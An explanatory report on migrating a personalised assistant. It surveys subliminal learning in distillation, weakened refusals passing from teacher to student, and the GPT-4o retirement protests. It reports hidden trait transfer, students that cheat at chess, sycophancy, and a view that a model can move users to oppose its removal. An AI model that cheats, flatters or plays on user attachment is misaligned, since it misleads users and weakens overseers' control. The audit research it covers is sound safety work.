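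Another vector made answers concise, which is close to Ruth's preference for short answers. Blank and colleagues report that when a vector was effective in steering the teacher, as this one was, the student acquired the trait from number lists. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang barely changed the teacher's style, and the students did not pick up those styles.

A vector also has side effects, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. These differ from model to model, which would explain why the lists mean nothing to another model. The table gives the share of answers naming cats, before and after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers:

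| Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Even within one family, changing the model size removed nearly all of the effect. The 67.7% is an average of six runs that varied widely, with a 95% interval of 49% to 86%. It also comes from a teacher that was given its preference through an instruction. When the researchers trained the preference into the teacher's weights instead, the student reached only 19.2%, after more training.

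Some traits that pass through distillation are too complex for a single steering vector to fully reproduce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%, and the best written instruction reached 29.8%.

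### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the teacher and student need not share starting weights after all. They used small open models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. Some versions share starting weights but were trained on their text in a different order, and others differ in both respects. They trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists that the teacher generated. They measured the probability that a student gave to that animal as the next word.

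They repeated this thousands of times with different training settings. The table's second column gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The last two columns give the rise in percentage points for those students only.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
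| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than expected by chance. For Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 students did so, compared with a 95th percentile of 586 under chance. But the effect was tiny. The untrained small models gave the chosen animals a probability of about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a rise of 0.8 points would rarely change the answer. Comparing 35.3 with 0.8 understates the gap, because the 0.8 excludes the 81% of students that did not beat every control.

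The earlier null results are compatible with this. Cloud and colleagues and Blank and colleagues looked for a clear change in a few students, while Tang and colleagues looked for any effect among thousands. Blank and colleagues could easily have missed a rise of 0.8 points. Their Qwen2.5-0.5B student named cats in 2.9% of answers (interval 2.4% to 3.3%), compared with 2.7% before training. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general use of language.

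The signal may also be simpler in very small models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only how often each number came first in a list. Training on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. Earlier studies of bigger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Another model could plausibly pick up simple frequencies more easily than subtle patterns, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

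Shared starting weights therefore seem to make transfer much stronger without being necessary. In a recent test with larger models, Dubiński and colleagues again found no transfer. A Nemotron student trained on answers from the letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

However, results from number lists may not apply to an assistant's conversations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Ruth's conversations cover far more subjects than number lists do.

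### When the student learns from probabilities

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. They first trained teachers on invented documents that treated bears as everyone's favourite animal. Students then wrote continuations of ordinary web and reference text, and software excluded any that mentioned an animal on its list. The students picked up the liking for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage.

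Much of this transfer is easier to explain than the owl result. The teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even where the text never mentions a bear, and the student learns to copy that. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed 43 animal names from the loss, and almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger one.

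A company that removes Ruth's details from the text but still trains on her assistant's probabilities may therefore leave her preferences in the data. Transfer doesn't require much data, either. In one test, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

How much of a preference passed to the student depended only partly on how strongly the teacher expressed it. Teachers given the statements about bears at the start of each document showed about as strong a preference for bears as teachers given them at the end, but passed on much less of it. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result greatly.

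### The disagreement over optimisers

Researchers disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, uses one learning rate for all weights, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred with Adam but not with SGD, and concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. They attribute this to a few weights with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's steps and obscure the trait's weaker signal.

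Tang and colleagues found that transfer was at least as strong with SGD as with AdamW, a variant of Adam, once they used a learning rate several hundred times larger. Blank and colleagues had matched the final training loss of the two methods, and say they could not reproduce an earlier positive result with SGD. Still, the positive results show that transfer doesn't always require an adaptive optimiser.

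Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on training with adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that transfer rises and then falls as an adapter's rank increases, and attributes the effect to adapter training. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer of animal preferences when they trained all the weights, although styles such as talking like a pirate did pass from steered teachers, more weakly. When Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of Pythia, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, but SGD produced some. They also cite a report by Feng that training all the weights does produce transfer with far more data.

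A company therefore can't prevent unintended traits from passing through just by choosing a different optimiser or avoiding adapters. Personal adapters deserve particular care, because researchers have found the effect most reliably in adapter training.

### Weakened refusals

Ordinary distillation can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher is safe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures how much more the student loses if the teacher's own refusals are weak. Its researchers subtracted the refusal direction from a teacher's internal state, at several strengths, while it answered 1,000 harmless questions. They trained one student on each set of answers and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same questions. The share of the damage that passed on is

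τ = (altered teacher's student − control student) / (altered teacher − unaltered teacher),

where each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Amount subtracted | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | τ for Llama 2 | τ for Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
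| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The control students ended only 1 or 2 points less safe than their teachers, so nearly all the damage came from the change to the teacher. Llama students stayed fairly safe until the teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while Qwen students got steadily worse. At the highest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were garbled, so the Llama result at that setting is less reliable.

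The training data consisted of ordinary answers in words, which may have shown some of the change, for instance by including fewer warnings. The study also lacked a control in which the researchers disturbed the teacher in a random direction. It still shows that a company can make a student less safe with data that contains no harmful requests.

### A neighbouring trait can come through instead

A student may acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, instructed teachers to love one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and checked how training on their output affected all 30. For a teacher with trait *z*, they measured the gain in each possible answer *z′* as

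SL(*z*, *z′*) = average of log [*p*<sub>after</sub>(*z′*) / *p*<sub>before</sub>(*z′*)]

over ten questions such as "Name your favorite color." A teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". A student of a vermilion-loving teacher ended up with gains of 10.9 for red, 6.2 for scarlet and only 0.2 for vermilion. Since these are logarithms, the last figure means that "vermilion" became only about 1.2 times as likely.

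The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in 24.7% of 900 cases, roughly seven times the rate expected by chance with 30 possible answers. In the other 75.3%, another answer gained more. The signal is therefore real but imprecise. Gains were larger among related traits in all 30 combinations of model, trait type and training data that the researchers examined.

When a teacher was given preferences for two colours with opposing vectors, one preference ended above the control and the other below it in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the vectors were aligned. A user's assistant usually has many preferences, so testing each one alone may be misleading.

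All these teachers and students started from the same model. If the same blurring affects assistants, a student of Ruth's assistant might become curt or skip explanations instead of just giving shorter answers. A test that only counts words would miss some of these changes.

### Could Ruth's preferences persist or leak?

The experiments planted simple traits on purpose. According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* article, the researchers consider traits such as favourite animals simplistic and want research on more complex ones. No study covered here used a real user's preferences. The table shows the closest evidence for each item on Ruth's list.

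| Ruth's item | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | A planted concise style | Passed through number lists to a student built on the same model |
| Email rule | A planted rule to answer in French after a female name | Passed partly |
| Nut allergy | None | Unknown |
| Friday's draft | None | Unknown |

The French rule matters because, like Ruth's email rule, it depends on a condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students learned from the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names or French. The students then answered in French for 23.5% of female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never for male names.

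The result varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students. When a student learned from the numbers alone, the rule appeared only after about 3.4 million examples. A tendency to break rules while working as an agent can also pass to students. When a teacher was steered to cheat at chess, students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

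A company could not rely on unintentional transfer to preserve Ruth's email rule. If her rule transferred only as well as the French one did, the successor would ignore it in about three quarters of cases. Her preference for short answers is more likely to transfer, but only if the successor starts from the same weights as her old assistant, and replacements often don't. Deliberate distillation on relevant prompts, as in Heirloom, works far better, and so does copying one sentence into her instructions.

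Ruth's preferences could in principle reach other users, because an assistant with her instructions in its context resembles the teacher model that was prompted to like owls. Suppose the company collects the assistant's answers, removes her name and personal details, and trains the next version of the same model on them. Her preference for brevity could influence that version even if no answer mentions it.

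One user's preferences would probably have very little influence. In the experiments, every training example came from a teacher with the planted trait, whereas Ruth's answers would be a tiny part of a company's data, mixed with those of people who want long answers. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect fades in such a mixture. A preference that most users share is more likely to survive, so a model trained on everyone's personalised answers might give terse answers to people who never asked for them. The risk to an individual is greatest when one person's assistant supplies most of the data, as it could in a small company.

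These experiments don't show that number lists or other unrelated text can reveal a personal fact such as an allergy. But a skill can pass through such text, so a company shouldn't rule out that a fact could too.

### What to check before reusing a personalised model's outputs

The safest approach is to remove the personal information before generating the data. If a company wants examples of well-written letters, it can give the prompts to the shared model without Ruth's instructions, memories or adapter. Removing her details from finished answers is less safe, because the trait may remain in the pattern of the answers. The company should also record which base model, adapter and instructions produced each answer, because nobody can reliably tell from the text later.

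If the developer needs the personalised answers, it should train two students from the same starting model, one on the personalised answers and the other on the shared model's answers to the same prompts. The tester then runs the same probes on both students without giving them any of Ruth's records. A difference larger than the variation between repeated training runs is evidence of a leak. The probes should cover refusals and related traits as well as the preferences on her list. For her email rule, some probes should be requests to send an email when no user has restricted sending, to see whether the student demands approval anyway.

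Testers should check a student model for inherited traits under the conditions in which customers will use it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* finds that a trait often disappears when the test context differs from the training context, so a student could pass in one format and show the trait in another. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that this can change a preference learned subliminally, so testers should use the compressed version that customers will get.

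A company that doesn't know what to look for can examine the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits by comparing the student's adapter with directions that stand for words in the base model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest auditing the data before training, because the weight changes the data would cause are related to the teacher's steering vector. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that finds and blocks a trait that isn't known in advance, but it assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. Ruth's email rule affects only some tasks, and the researchers left conditional traits for later work.

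Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's should greatly reduce the transfer of traits through sampled text, but the company still needs the two-student test, especially if it trains on the teacher's probabilities. It should run the test in the same teacher-to-student direction as the real distillation.

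## Retiring the old model

The last step of a migration is withdrawing the old model. While it still runs, Ruth can compare its answers with the successor's, ask it about a missing record, or switch back to it. Afterwards, she has only what she or the company saved. The best-documented case of a withdrawal is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT twice.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o while the company watched how much they used it. On August 12, he announced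 that it was back for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI (2026) gave that notice 15 days ahead, announcing on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand among users who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

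Existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3.

GPT-4o also remained in OpenAI's API, through which other software uses the company's models, but not in the version that ChatGPT users knew. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the regularly updated ChatGPT version from the API on February 17 without having published a fixed copy of its later form. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, so anyone who switched to the API after February 17 to keep using GPT-4o got an older version than the one they had lost.

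### What protesters said they had lost

Three studies sorted the protesters' posts into categories. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts in Japanese and English, over 90% of them from X, collected within 48 hours of the first removal. Naito and a GPT-5 model each put every post into one of six categories. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two people read and coded all of them. Wu's study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini did the main coding.

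The table groups their results by kind of loss. Naito's and Lai's figures are shares of all posts. Wu's are shares of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could count under two reasons.

| What users lost | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working habits | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| Manner and relationship | 58% | 27% | 37% for trust and relationship, 31% for style and quality of answers |
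| Choice | No separate category | 5% | 29%, including other rights and fair treatment |

Ruth's loss would be most like that of users who lost working habits. One user in Lai's sample had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Lai classes 13% of posts as showing practical dependence, but the counts for individual codes suggest that most of these were about feeling respected and understood. Lai coded only 55 posts, the 4% in the table, for productivity.

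Many more posts were about the model's manner or a relationship with it. In Naito's sample, 78% of Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of English ones. Naito attributes this to cultural differences, though the two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that mentioned personalised help or a shared working history also mentioned trust or a relationship.

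Some of these users would not accept a successor as the same assistant, even if it had every saved memory. One of them, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Keeman and Keeman found similar empathy scores for GPT-4o and newer models, but an average score from an AI judge may miss what one person valued.

The third loss was the ability to choose. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also made demands in terms of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% made such demands. Language about grief and friendship was not clearly more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice. Lai concludes that removing the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, but found only that the two kinds of language appeared together. Lai measured both with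 a word search, which found at most 16% of the posts that human readers had marked as mentioning a loss of choice, so the 5% in the table is much too low.

Restoring GPT-4o would have met only some of the demands. Wu's data include 27,560 posts that contain a demand. In 42% of them, users asked OpenAI to restore or keep the model, and in 46% they asked the company to explain its decisions and answer for them. In the other 12%, they asked for a fairer transition, for instance with more notice or a better replacement.

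### What the posts can and cannot show

These percentages are shares of posts, not of users. In Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts wrote about ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to use the hashtag, and the samples also miss people who were upset but didn't post about it. The studies therefore identify kinds of loss, but they can't show how many GPT-4o users experienced each one.

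The coding adds some uncertainty. Naito reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 between the two coders. However, they disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, which gives a raw agreement of 0.82, so the reported figure looks uncorrected. Correcting it would lower it to about 0.70. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. Agreement between one human reader and the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the main reasons, and was lowest for personalised help and shared history.

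OpenAI's usage figure has the opposite weakness. A person who stopped choosing GPT-4o may have come to prefer GPT-5.2, or may have switched early because they expected another removal. None of the three studies followed individual users to see whether they adapted. A company could learn more by surveying a random sample of the old model's users before the switch and again a few months later.

### What companies promise

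A company can promise to keep a user's data, keep the old model's weights, or keep the old model available without promising that the successor will behave the same way.

OpenAI's assurance that earlier conversations can carry over applies only to data. The company could fully meet it even if the successor has Ruth's email rule in its records but breaks it.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore run an old model again, but the commitment gives Ruth no right to use one. Anthropic explains that the cost of offering models rises roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to paying users. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation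 commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it isn't committing to do this for every model.

Even access to the old model doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Wu notes that the protesters also objected to this switching while GPT-4o was still available.

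Notice periods vary widely. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about four weeks' notice before retiring GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. Companies that build on these models usually get more notice, as the table shows for OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and Microsoft, which offers models through its cloud service.

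| Service | Notice | Overlap or later access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 to 90 days in the cases above | Sometimes, for paying users |
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Sometimes, as paid dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Opus 3 on request |
| Microsoft's cloud | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Replacement available for testing about 90 days ahead |

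OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons. According to its API page, the company announced GPT-4o's shutdown on October 14, 2026, and set it for January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for a model that seems to qualify for six, and the page gives no reason for the shorter notice. Someone complained in a thread on the OpenAI community forum that the company had not given the required notice.

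Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but now rarely gives much more. It gave 189 days' notice for Opus 3, but every retirement date it has set since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days after the announcement. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so customers can plan before the formal notice.

When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have trained further, so the behaviour stored in their weights becomes unavailable. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new training through the self-service platform. A company that relied on a version it had trained needs to save its training examples and find another way to reproduce the behaviour.

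### Should the old behaviour survive?

Users who build their work around an assistant come to depend on its behaviour, which is one argument for keeping it. Wu points out that a new model can be better on average but worse for particular people. Large organisations can protect themselves through contracts or their own technical staff, but individuals usually can't. Another argument is autonomy, since a competent adult may reasonably prefer a weaker model, just as a writer may prefer an old word processor.

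Some of GPT-4o's appeal may have come from behaviour that harmed people. OpenAI updated the model on April 25, 2025, and reversed the update four days later because the answers had become too agreeable. An assistant that praises a user's bad plan pleases her but leaves her worse off. The newer models that Keeman and Keeman tested were better at recognising a user in crisis. Naito warns that keeping an old model with known weaknesses can put users at risk, and that users' attachment makes a model harder to change the longer a company waits.

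Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who considers the protest itself a safety concern, because an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. This may be true of some users, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to retire a model, because every complaint would then count in favour of removal, including complaints about lost work. Evidence of harm has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of how the model responds to delusions or dangerous plans.

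OpenAI's conduct does not suggest an emergency either. It offered GPT-4o to paying users for six months after restoring it, and it cited low use and better replacements as its reasons for retiring the model. A safety problem can justify withdrawing a model quickly, but a company that retires one because few people use it has time to give proper notice.

The two sides conflict less over one user's list. Ruth chose her email rule and her preference for short answers, so both should carry over, whatever was wrong with the old model. She never asked for praise, so if the old model praised every draft she wrote, the company can drop that habit. The case is harder when a user did ask for warmth. A successor could keep an encouraging tone and still tell that user that the budget in her report doesn't add up. The studies of the protest don't show whether people who miss GPT-4o would accept that.

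### Planning the withdrawal

The notice period should cover at least one full cycle of the user's work. If Ruth writes a grant report every quarter, 30 days may not include one. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on December 23, 2026, a month after announcing the retirement. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans consider its replacement inferior. The notice should state which records will move, what changed in testing and how long the user can return to the old model.

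During the overlap, only one model should be able to act. If both can send email, Ruth's colleague Tom may get the same question twice. The successor can receive copies of her requests, with a test email account and its own copy of the memory store. If the two share a store, the old model will read notes that the new one wrote, making the comparison unfair. It may also be impossible to give both models the same settings, because recent Claude models reject custom values for temperature, which controls how random the output is.

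Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to start comparing models side by side as soon as the company announces a retirement, using the prompts and conversations that matter most to them. It also recommends turning on memory and search of past chats, and putting instructions in a project. A user who can't describe what she liked can ask Claude to review her favourite conversations and write instructions from them. Ruth should do this while the old model is still available, so that she can check the result against it. Anthropic admits that these methods can't fully reproduce a particular model. OpenAI advises programmers to run typical requests on both models and compare output, speed and cost. Neither company's advice mentions probes for a user's constraints, so Ruth should add her own.

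The company should decide in advance what would make it return to the old model. One email sent without approval is enough reason to stop the successor from sending any more, whereas a few overlong answers call for a change to the instructions. Going back requires the old memory store, search index and prompts as well as the old model. The company must also carry over any changes made since the switch. If it restores last month's copy without them, the old model may resume a draft that Ruth has cancelled or follow a rule she has revoked.

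A company can switch back to the old model only until its retirement date. After that, Anthropic's API returns an error for requests to the model, and any automatic fallback to it stops working. The company should therefore finish testing early enough to fix any problems it finds. It should also keep its prompts and tests in its own files, since OpenAI scheduled its hosted prompt and testing tools to shut down on November 30, 2026.

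The conditions for deleting an old memory store also apply to the rest of the old state, and someone should first account for every open commitment. There is little reason to keep the old state longer in case the old model returns, because companies rarely bring one back and Ruth's private history would remain exposed in the meantime. She should keep her own list, the original messages behind it and the probes. She will probably need them again soon, because Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.
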